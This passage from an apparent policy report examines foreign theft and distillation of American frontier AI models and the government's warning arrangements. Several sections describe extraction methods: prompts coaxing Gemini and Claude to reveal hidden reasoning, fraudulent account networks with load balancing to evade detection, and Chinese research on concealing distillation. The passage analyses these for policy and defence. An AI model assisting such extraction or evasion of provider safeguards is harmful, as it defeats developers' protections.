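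The duty to warn developers is less clear. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), a fact sheet issued the same day, states that the memorandum makes collection on competitors' operations against the AI sector "a top-tier intelligence priority". It also says that AI developers will receive the "timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information" they need to protect their inventions. GovCIO Media's *New White House Memo Directs National Security Agencies on AI* attributes both phrases to the memorandum itself, but neither is in its public text. That text orders a review of priorities but does not set one, and it commits the government to "appropriate" assistance "as necessary".

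The missing orders may be in the memorandum's classified annex. Biden said only that the annex covers additional sensitive issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI, and a plan for collecting intelligence on China would naturally go there. Or the fact sheet may have described a review as if it were a decision. Either way, a laboratory that received no warning could not have sued over it, because the memorandum creates no enforceable rights.

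### From a priority to a report

A "top-tier" priority matters because the agencies have far too few linguists, analysts and human sources to answer all their questions. The President sets broad priorities, and ODNI turns them into the framework, which pairs topics with countries and other foreign actors and ranks the pairs. If the theft of American AI rises in the ranking for China, officials can justify shifting people and money to it from other work.

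They then break the priority into questions that a collector can answer, such as whether a certain Chinese company has asked a hacking group for an American model's weights. The NSA looks for foreign accounts or networks where people would discuss this, and the CIA checks whether any of its sources has access to the information. If neither agency has access, a high priority only gives them a reason to seek it, and recruiting a well-placed source can take years.

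An executive order of October 2022 also bars the NSA from collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a commercial advantage. The agency may track a Chinese laboratory's attempts to steal AI models, but it may not copy the laboratory's methods to benefit OpenAI.

After the NSA intercepts a communication, its staff decrypt and translate it and write a report for officials. They normally replace an American company's name with a phrase such as "a US company", unless the reader needs the name to understand the intelligence. An official who wants to warn the company may first have to ask for its name. Analysts at the CIA or elsewhere then combine the report with others into an assessment, which can reach the White House without anyone warning the company.

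### What became of the tasks

All the deadlines for the work on theft fell after Biden left office. The review of priorities was due on 22 January 2025, two days into President Trump's second term, and the list of critical nodes was due in April. On his first day, Trump revoked the executive order under which Biden had issued the memorandum, but the memorandum stayed in force until June 2026, when Trump replaced it with NSPM-11.

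Most of the tasks that officials are known to have completed concern other matters. The White House published the required framework for the government's own use of AI on the day of the signing, according to its fact sheet. In November and December 2024, the AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart published results from testing an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release, which more or less met an order to test at least two models. Biden had also asked the NSA's centre and other agencies to publish unclassified guidance on threats to AI systems, and the data-security guidance of May 2025 fits that description.

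No public record shows that ODNI finished the review or the list. Both would probably be classified, so the lack of a record is weak evidence that the work wasn't done. Outsiders can't tell whether the "top-tier priority" in the fact sheet was ever put into practice. The memorandum has ended, but the priority may survive, because the framework is a separate document and a higher ranking could have stayed in place.

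### How anyone would notice that weights had gone

The laboratory has the first chance to catch a theft, while the data is leaving. Three terabytes, a plausible size for a leading model, would take a little under seven hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the laboratory capped outbound traffic at a hundredth of that speed, copying would take about four weeks. In theory, a tight cap hardly affects customers, because a model's ordinary output is text, which is much smaller than the weights. Anthropic's 2025 protections included an early version of this control, which limits traffic out of the systems that hold the weights and can block a suspicious flow.

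The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some called them an excellent defence with little effect on legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and disruptive. A thief can also shrink the file by storing each number less precisely, often to a quarter of its size with a modest loss of quality. A cap protects only the connection it is applied to, so it does not protect a second copy on a researcher's laptop or on the servers of a customer who runs the model. Someone also has to review the records, as the Ding case at Google showed.

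The second chance to detect a theft comes from abroad. To use stolen weights, a foreign organisation has to move them, find enough chips and assign engineers to run the model. The people involved send messages and talk to colleagues, and the NSA or a CIA source may pick up some of it. This could reveal a theft that the victim missed. But an engineer who writes that he has "the American model" might mean stolen weights, a distilled copy or a model that its developer had released for anyone to download. The agency would need the laboratory's help to tell these apart.

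The last chance is that the model itself turns up, as has happened with leaks that didn't involve a state. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta's LLaMA spread online in March 2023, after the company gave researchers access. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model whose answers closely resembled those of a model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive then confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an older model.

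Investigators can identify a stolen model more reliably when they have the suspect file, because they can compare its weights with the original's. Light retraining changes the weights a little but usually leaves an obvious match. If the foreign company only lets people query its model, investigators have to judge by its answers, and a model distilled from the original may share the original's phrasing and mistakes without containing any of its weights. If a military or intelligence service runs the stolen model on its own closed network, outsiders cannot test it.

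### The public record

No public case, on Toner's list or elsewhere, shows that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The March 2025 edition of ODNI's Annual Threat Assessment, an unclassified survey of foreign threats prepared for Congress, judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. It also said that China had stolen "hundreds of gigabytes" of intellectual property from companies on three continents. It named no stolen AI model, and the weights of a single leading model are larger than that total.

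The assessment is of little use for ruling out a theft, because it deals with broad trends and the agencies leave out whatever would expose a source. A laboratory may also keep a loss secret, as OpenAI did in 2023, or never discover it. RAND noted that most intrusions by the best-resourced groups go undetected for years. Models have been worth a state's effort to steal for only a few years, so a theft from 2024 could still be undetected.

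The lack of a publicly known case is some evidence that no state has stolen frontier weights. If someone put the chance of such a theft at 20 per cent, and thought one theft in four would have become public by now, hearing of no case should lower their estimate to about 16 per cent. Both starting figures are invented, but the estimate should fall only slightly for any kind of theft that would probably stay secret. It should fall further for thefts that ended in a public release, because rival developers and thousands of users would have examined the model and might well have recognised it.

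A state also has reasons not to steal model weights. Stolen weights quickly become outdated as laboratories release better models, running them takes scarce chips, and getting caught could bring sanctions. Distillation carries much less risk and gives a company something it can sell openly. These reasons matter more to a company that wants a product than to an intelligence service that wants a hacking tool without the developer's restrictions. The intelligence service is also less likely to leave public evidence of the theft.

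## DeepSeek and the companies' own evidence, January 2025 to February 2026

American companies have described distillation in far more detail than anyone has described the theft of weights. The dispute became public in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and OpenAI accused it of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In February 2026 OpenAI and Google reported further attempts at distillation, and Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges by three Chinese laboratories. The companies appear to have good evidence of who used their services, but they know much less about how the answers were used. Outsiders can check very little of this evidence.

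### The accusation against DeepSeek

DeepSeek, an offshoot of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced its own reasoning model, o1, four months earlier and had hidden the full steps from users, partly to stop competitors from training on them. R1 came close to o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, and DeepSeek let anyone download it.

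About a week later, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. He did not say what the evidence was (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI made the same accusation to the Financial Times but would not give the newspaper any evidence, according to Gizmodo.

After R1's release, OpenAI and Microsoft, its partner and cloud provider, began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorisation, according to the Bloomberg account that OODA Loop carried. Bloomberg also reported that in autumn 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people they thought might be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface. Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually* reported that the two companies were closing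 accounts they suspected of distillation. The headline refers to the lawsuits OpenAI faced over the books and articles it had trained on, a complaint about OpenAI that may be fair but has no bearing on what DeepSeek did.

In April 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party judged it "highly likely" in its report *DeepSeek Unmasked* that DeepSeek had distilled leading American models. According to the Committee, DeepSeek's staff had used aliases and bought dozens of accounts through international banking channels to hide their identities and payments. OpenAI told the Committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract reasoning steps, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. It also said that some of R1's phrasing and reasoning resembled that of its own models.

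The Committee is part of Congress and does not have to follow the intelligence agencies' standards, although its phrase "highly likely" resembles the language they use to express probability. For this finding, it cited a letter from OpenAI and meetings with American industry leaders, who expressed "high confidence". The companies supplying the evidence were DeepSeek's competitors. The Committee's summary calls the distillation "unlawful", but the detailed finding mentions only a breach of the companies' terms of service.

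### DeepSeek's account of its training

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek built R1. The company started with V3-Base, a model that had been through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It then trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, to reason through reinforcement learning alone, rewarding it for solving problems with checkable answers. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages.

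To build R1 itself, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning. It next had the model generate many candidate answers and kept the best ones. These answers and other material that did not involve reasoning made up about 800,000 samples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). DeepSeek used the samples for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. An American model's outputs could have entered R1's training through the pretraining text, the early examples or the 800,000 samples, or DeepSeek could have used such a model as a grader.

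In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In the supplement, which GMT8 Press quotes, DeepSeek wrote that V3-Base's training data came only from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it "did not intentionally" add synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of pretraining. It acknowledged that some web pages contain answers from OpenAI's models, so V3-Base could have learned from them indirectly.

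That admission weakens one popular argument against DeepSeek. Mahmood (2026) told the House Committee in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT because DeepSeek had distilled on such a large scale. Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. A model trained on enough ChatGPT transcripts from the web could also identify itself as ChatGPT, even if nobody at DeepSeek had queried OpenAI's models.

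The referees could judge DeepSeek's method, but they had to rely on the company's account of its training data, which it did not publish. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the referees, said the company "basically showed its hand", which lets others verify and improve its algorithms. Another referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, thought other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work showed that the method was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples. DeepSeek therefore may not have needed OpenAI's outputs, but this does not establish whether it used them.

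DeepSeek also denied only part of OpenAI's accusation. It denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but OpenAI had also accused DeepSeek employees of using OpenAI's models as graders and filters. Both companies could be telling the truth if the employees used the models only in that way, or if they collected reasoning steps that never went into R1.

### The disclosures of February 2026

OpenAI wrote to the House Committee again on 12 February 2026. In the letter, quoted in the Taipei Times (2026), it said that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached the models through "obfuscated third-party routers", services that forward a request and hide where it came from. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically, according to the Reuters report in The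 News.

OpenAI made a more cautious claim about other Chinese providers and some university laboratories. It said they were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for building a competitor through distillation, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), but this statement does not say that distillation took place. In the letter, OpenAI also reported attempts from Russia, according to Mahmood. The passages that he and the press quote describe methods but give no volumes.

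On the same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises before users see it. One prompt told Gemini to keep its "thinking content" in the same language as the user's. The questions covered many subjects in languages other than English, so Google inferred that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in those languages. Google's systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the hidden reasoning. Ars Technica noted in *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* that Google did not detail its countermeasures.

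Google attributed extraction attempts in general to companies and researchers around the world, but named none of them. It did not blame any country for the distillation it described, although Mahmood cites its report as an accusation against Chinese companies. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, later proposed a definition of adversarial distillation that covers only work for a foreign adversary or for organisations under its jurisdiction or direction, so some of what Google described might not count. Google also said it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. A commercial laboratory that buys accounts is not such a group, so this does not settle whether a government encouraged any of the distillation.

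Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, gave by far the most specific account. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed each distillation campaign to a named laboratory with "high confidence".

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought from Claude | How Anthropic identified it |
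|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading of answers; safe rewordings of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product plans |

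Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed and to write it out step by step. This produced the kind of training data that hidden reasoning steps would otherwise supply.

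Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused the three laboratories of violating "corporate law", but Anthropic itself accused them of breaking its terms of service and its ban on use from China. According to Lawfare, Anthropic later sent lawmakers a letter accusing operators affiliated with Alibaba of a further 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026.

### How a provider recognises distillation

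The provider sees the text of each prompt, the account that sent it, the payment method, the network address, the time and other technical details of the request. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that sort traffic by type, to look for prompts suited to training another model. It uses other tools to look for accounts that act together.

Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. An honest customer might send that prompt, but Anthropic treats it as a sign of distillation when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

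DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and synchronized their traffic, which helps to connect them. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, in which software spreads work over many accounts to keep traffic constant and avoid detection. Spreading the work evidently helps, since sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each, which a single programmer could produce in a few weeks.

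The laboratories often bought access from resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic traced such networks to laboratories by comparing IP addresses, metadata and infrastructure. In some cases, other companies confirmed seeing the same users on their own platforms.

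False positives are common because honest customers use the same techniques as distillers. The Frontier Model Forum, the frontier laboratories' industry body, lists several in its *Issue Brief* (2026). Distillers ask a model to show its reasoning on hard science problems, to criticise someone else's reasoning, or to explain how it graded an answer. A more elaborate method is to train a second program to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, then adjust the student until the program can't tell them apart. The Forum notes that each method also has benign uses. A company testing its own chatbot or a researcher running a benchmark may send thousands of nearly identical prompts in an afternoon.

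Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag honest customers if distillers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 accounts in a million belong to distillers, and that the classifier catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 950 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so fewer than one in eleven flagged accounts would belong to a distiller. Any provider with millions of users faces this problem. Looking for groups of linked accounts reduces the error, but a legitimate reseller may also put hundreds of clients behind one address and one payment card.

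A provider can protect itself without closing an account. Google Threat Intelligence Group mentions real-time defences that can make answers less useful for training a student model. Presumably a customer whom Google flags by mistake could get worse answers without being told why.

### What the answers are worth to a student model

If Claude's answers in the 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, they would total about 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, a comparison of models on medical exams. Claude's answers would equal about 0.1 per cent of that. If they averaged 5,000 tokens, which is plausible for coding tasks, the share would be about 0.5 per cent. No laboratory could replace pretraining with this amount of text.

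Fine-tuning needs far less data. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are about 16 times the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used at that stage for R1. DeepSeek, the company at the centre of the public dispute, was by far the smallest of the three users. Its 150,000 exchanges come to less than a fifth of R1's set and under 1 per cent of all the exchanges Anthropic counted.

The token count probably understates what DeepSeek gained, because some of its prompts asked Claude to grade answers. A grade may be only a few tokens long, but in reinforcement learning it determines which answers the student model learns to repeat from among its own much longer ones.

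Experiments confirm that a small amount of the right data can greatly improve a model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company fine-tuned the 32-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen, a smaller open model, on 800,000 samples from R1. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47 per cent when DeepSeek instead trained it through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, without R1's samples.

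Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used even less data in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*. They collected reasoning steps and answers to about 59,000 questions from one of Google's Gemini models, selected 1,000 of these examples and fine-tuned another 32-billion-weight Qwen model on those alone. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the model's score on the same competition from 8 of 30 problems to 15. The campaign that Google caught used more prompts than their full set of questions.

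Earlier models trained on another model's output learned less from it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude would contain the same amount if they averaged 1,000 tokens each. People rated the fine-tuned models' answers highly, but the models had picked up ChatGPT's style and showed almost no improvement on tasks that the training data did not cover. Newer models trained this way probably did better because they started from stronger base models and had reasoning steps to learn from.

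All these student models were much weaker than their teachers, so the results provide little evidence of what a laboratory would gain if its own model were already near the frontier. No comparable experiment shows what MiniMax or Moonshot gained. Anthropic asserts that the Chinese laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models, but it offers no measurement. It also has an interest in making this claim, because it supports export controls on AI chips and blaming distillation helps explain why Chinese laboratories have kept up despite them.

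Mahmood concedes that the effect is hard to estimate, but argues that Chinese models' steady lag of about seven months points to distillation, because independent research would not produce such a regular gap. The lag might also stay fairly constant because Chinese laboratories read the same published research, hire from the same pool of engineers and work with fewer advanced chips.

### Looking for traces in the finished model

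Investigators would not have to rely on the provider's logs if they could tell from a finished model which model it was distilled from. Researchers have tried to do this mainly by comparing models' answers. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used two tests. The first used prompts designed to trick a model into misstating its name or developer. The second measured how closely its answers resembled those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most of the well-known models examined showed a high degree of distillation by these measures, except Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao. Tests that flag most models aren't much help in singling out one company, and a model can misstate its identity simply because it was trained on text from the web.

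Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, looked for evidence in writing style. In 2025 it trained classifiers to recognise text from four families of models, then tested them on output from models they had not seen. The classifiers assigned 74.2 per cent of R1's texts to OpenAI. This is some evidence of a link, because the classifiers could also decline to name a family. But they found no match for almost all the text from Phi-4, which Microsoft openly trained on large amounts of synthetic data from OpenAI's models. The test therefore missed a known case of training on OpenAI's output, and its result for R1 may only reflect a similar style.

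A resemblance also doesn't show how the data reached DeepSeek. R1 could have learned OpenAI's phrasing from direct queries, from web pages or from another model trained on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI itself told the House Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek had probably also made training data with leading open-source models, some of which might have learned from OpenAI's outputs.

A watermark, which a provider adds by slightly biasing its model's choice of words, would be stronger evidence. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in 2024 that a student model trained on watermarked output picks up a detectable trace. In their tests, they could identify the student with less than a one in 100,000 risk of a false alarm, even when only 5 per cent of its training text carried the watermark. However, the provider has to add the watermark before the distiller collects the data, and the distiller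 may try to remove it by rewording the answers.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes papers by Chinese researchers on hiding distillation, both from the original model's provider and in the finished student model. In one from 2025, Wang Yifan and colleagues at the University of Science and Technology of China tried to reduce the unusual features that a model's defences are designed to detect. These papers show what researchers know how to attempt, but not that DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax used these methods.

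### What the companies cannot establish alone

Anthropic's strongest evidence is request metadata that it says leads to named DeepSeek researchers and senior Moonshot staff. If it does, it is hard to believe that the accounts belonged to unconnected customers. But Anthropic has not published the metadata, and knowing who used an account doesn't show who gave the instruction. Senior staff might have run a company programme, or a team might have bought access from a reseller because Anthropic doesn't sell it in China.

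The cost is little help in determining whether a government was involved. At $15 per million tokens, which Anthropic charged for output from its mid-priced Sonnet models, 13 billion tokens would cost about $195,000. Long prompts could multiply that several times, and a reseller might charge more or less. Even so, a research team at a large AI company could plausibly spend that much without approval from its board or a government ministry.

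The provider also can't see how an answer is used after sending it. MiniMax's quick switch to the new Claude model and the match with its product plans make training by far the most likely purpose, but they don't show which answers MiniMax kept, which models it trained on them or how much those models improved. Only MiniMax's training records and engineers could settle that, and American companies can't compel a Chinese rival to provide access to either. A US court could order disclosure in a lawsuit, but it would have trouble enforcing the order in China.

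Government knowledge is the hardest of the three to establish from a server log. DeepSeek's requests for safe ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders do not establish state involvement, because Chinese law requires every public chatbot to avoid such subjects, and a company would want this data whether or not an official had asked for it. The House Select Committee on the CCP pointed out that DeepSeek operates in a state-subsidised technology corridor and has ties to a state-linked laboratory. Mahmood went further and described an "illicit, state-backed campaign". Subsidies and ties give officials a way to influence a company, but neither the Committee nor Mahmood cited an order, a report to a ministry or a conversation in which an official learned of the distillation.

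American intelligence agencies can look abroad for evidence of that kind, but they need the providers' account details and network addresses to know whose communications to look for. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that the agencies made their own accusations against DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies in September 2026.

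## How warnings reach the laboratories: the commitments of April to June 2026

In three documents issued between 23 April and 5 June 2026, the White House promised AI companies more help against foreign theft. The documents direct agencies to work with the laboratories, but largely let the agencies decide what to share and when. Agencies usually remove much of the detail from a warning based on intelligence before it reaches a laboratory, because the detail could reveal how they obtained it. Laboratories share information with the agencies partly under a 2015 law, which Congress has let lapse twice and which now runs to 11 December 2026.

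### What the White House promised

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed NSTM-4 on 23 April. The memorandum accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation, according to AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). It named no company. Kratsios added on X that the culprits were using "tens of thousands of proxies", as quoted by Defense One (2026).

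NSTM-4 makes four commitments. The most useful to a laboratory is a promise to share information about foreign attempts at distillation, "including the tactics employed and actors involved" (quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The names of the actors would fill the main gap in the providers' own evidence. The government also promised to help companies coordinate their defences, to develop best practices with them, and to explore ways of holding the perpetrators accountable. Digital Policy Alert lists no lead agency or deadline for any of the four commitments. Kratsios's office advises the President and collects no intelligence, so it depends on other agencies for the promised information about actors.

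Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), followed on 2 June. It declares a policy of protecting "American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries", but none of its tasks specifically addresses model theft. Its section on crime covers people who use AI to break into computers.

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 30 days to form a clearinghouse for newly discovered software flaws. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House launched it under the name Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes a system that checks reports, removes duplicates and discloses confirmed flaws through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University. A laboratory benefits if it runs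 the flawed software, but the clearinghouse is not meant to tell it who is trying to break in.

The same three agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers could give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the NSA's director would decide which models qualify. The scheme would bring the NSA and the laboratories into regular contact. It would also give more people access to unreleased models, which is presumably why the order calls for "insider-risk" protections.

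President Trump signed NSPM-11 three days after the order. Section 4(c) gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days, until 3 October, to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies". The partnerships are meant to secure the most advanced American AI, "including from malicious distillation attacks". The NSA's director, whom Government Executive names as General Joshua Rudd, is to work through the agency's AI Security Center.

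The agencies must form the partnerships but can choose what they cover. According to the White House text, the partnerships "may include" threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, mock attacks on AI systems, joint security research, protection for data centres, and the kind of technical support that defence contractors get. An agency could therefore comply by running a joint research project without ever sending a warning. Help with vetting may be the most valuable, because an employer can call an applicant's references but cannot check whether the applicant's contacts appear in intelligence files.

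Section 4(c) assigns no task to the FBI or CISA, which is odd because both are among a laboratory's usual contacts in government. The memorandum directs agencies to coordinate their approaches to companies, but only "when practicable".

### How NSPM-11 differs from the memorandum it replaced

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that National Security Memorandum 25 would put "more resources and more personnel" into countering threats to the AI sector, according to ASIS International. The memorandum's orders on theft began with a review of intelligence priorities. NSPM-11 instead directs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise "the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies" that threaten the United States, along with foreign uses of AI and policies on it. Analysts who study a Chinese company's models may well find signs of distillation, but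 the order does not quite direct them to find out what foreign laboratories are stealing.

The public text of NSPM-11 also drops the old memorandum's list of weak points in the AI supply chain and its instructions on foreign investment, though a classified annex, which was due by 3 September, could contain more. In place of these provisions, the laboratories get a named office at the NSA, an explicit reference to distillation and a date. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* blames the old memorandum for "ideological mandates" and for making the government depend on single vendors, but does not criticise its provisions on theft. Their removal may therefore be a side effect of replacing the whole document.

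### What the agencies have delivered

The joint advisory of 8 September most clearly fulfils the promise in NSTM-4, because it describes tactics and names companies. It came nearly twenty weeks after the promise. The partnerships under NSPM-11 are harder to check because the memorandum does not require the agencies to announce them or identify the companies. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether the agencies met the October deadline.

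CISA's role is uncertain. Nick Andersen, its executive assistant director for cybersecurity, said after the June order that the agency would have "a foot in every single one" of the government's areas of AI security, including helping developers secure their models. Cybersecurity Dive noted that more than a thousand staff had left CISA, including AI security experts. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that by November the White House was promoting a new AI task force, and CISA was absent from the public discussion of it. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators.

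### From a classified report to a telephone call

Most intelligence about a planned theft first appears in a report that nobody at the laboratory is allowed to read. An official who wants to warn the laboratory may first have to ask for its name, which NSA reports normally leave out. The official then needs permission from the agency that produced the report, known as the originator, because an agency that only received the report may not declassify it or give it to an outsider without that permission. If an allied service supplied part of the information, that service usually has to agree as well.

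The agency that issued a report can approve a tearline, a version that keeps the substance but omits anything that points to the source. Intelligence Community Directive 209 sets the rules for tearlines and encourages agencies to write them, preferably when they first issue the report. A tearline can still be classified, at a lower level than the full report, so laboratory security staff without clearances need an unclassified one.

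An agency can deliver the warning in several ways:

- The FBI notifies the victim. An agent from the local field office usually telephones or visits, passes on the indicators and asks for the company's logs.
- The NSA shares it through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which suits technical exchanges with a company that already has a contact there.
- CISA contacts the company privately or publishes an alert. An alert reaches every laboratory at once, but also reaches the attackers.
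- Officials brief cleared employees in a secure room. They can give more detail this way, but those employees may not repeat it to uncleared colleagues who run the servers.

The last option depends on the company having staff with security clearances. According to the White House fact sheet, the Defense Department agreed with eight AI companies in May 2026 to put their systems on its classified networks. Companies that do such work will normally have some cleared staff, but a smaller developer may have none.

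AI is also not one of the 16 sectors, such as energy and finance, that the government recognises as critical infrastructure. Designation would bring free help after incidents and tailored, real-time threat intelligence, according to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026). The article covers a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, for a designation that would include model weights as well as data centres and chips, with CISA in charge. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that frontier models would probably be covered one day, perhaps through the existing information technology sector. He also expected agencies to fight over which of them would lead.

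### A hypothetical warning

The following example is invented. On 20 February the NSA intercepts a conversation between two members of a Chinese hacking group. One of them has bought the password of a technician at a contractor that maintains an American laboratory's storage servers. The hacker plans to log in from a certain rented server in the second week of March and copy a model's weights. An allied service has separately told the NSA that the group works for a Chinese ministry.

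| Step | What drops out | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA writes a classified report | Most of the speakers' words; the laboratory's name | The group, the ministry, the contractor, the server's address, the date and the aim of copying weights |
| The originator and the ally review it | The ministry, because the ally refuses; the date, because only two people knew it | The group, the contractor, the address and the aim |
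| The NSA writes an unclassified tearline | The group's name; the aim, which also came only from the conversation | Foreign hackers may have a password from the contractor and may use this address |
| The FBI calls the laboratory | Any account of how the government knows | The contractor's name, the address and a request to check log-ins since early February |

With this information, the laboratory can cancel the contractor's passwords, search its logs for the address, look for unusual transfers and preserve the evidence for the FBI. The contractor's name stays useful longer than the address, since the group can rent another server with a new address in minutes.

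The laboratory does not know that the hackers want the weights, that they have set a date or that a ministry is behind them. Its security team could reasonably treat the call as a warning about an ordinary stolen password and deal with it after more urgent work. If the team knew the hackers' aim, it might cut off all outside access to the systems that store the model.

A late warning can do as much damage as a vague one. If the report, the review and the tearline each take five days, the FBI calls on 7 March, the day before the second week begins. Even a carefully edited warning can also expose its source. If the laboratory cancels one technician's password just before the operation, the hackers may guess that someone overheard them. The law requires the agencies to protect sources and methods, so an official may prefer to wait until the warning could plausibly have come from a second source.

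The last step can easily fail, as it did in September 2015, when an FBI agent telephoned the Democratic National Committee to say that Russian hackers had got into its network. The switchboard put him through to a technical contractor, who was not sure the caller worked for the FBI. The contractor made a cursory search, found nothing and did not answer later calls. The committee did not bring in outside investigators until the following spring. A laboratory that already knows its FBI contact avoids at least this problem, which is a modest argument for the partnerships in NSPM-11.

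### Why no agency has a duty to warn of theft

The intelligence agencies have a formal duty to warn under Intelligence Community Directive 191, which James Clapper signed as Director of National Intelligence in July 2015. It applies when an agency acquires credible and specific information about an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone, including a foreigner. The duty would cover a plan to bomb a staffed data centre but not a plan to copy a model stored there.

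There are practical reasons to require warnings only for threats to life. Nobody can reverse a death, and credible reports of a specific murder plot are rare enough for officials to consider each one. Hacking is far more common, and a duty to warn every company that a foreign service might steal from would force the NSA to risk its access to foreign networks over some fairly trivial thefts. Even for threats to life, the directive lets an agency stay silent if a warning would unduly endanger its sources, methods or personnel.

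The directive requires agencies to record a decision to withhold a warning in some cases, but not when the warning would tell a laboratory about the theft of a model. This makes it difficult for an inspector general or a congressional committee to find out later how often officials withheld these warnings, or whether their reasons were good.

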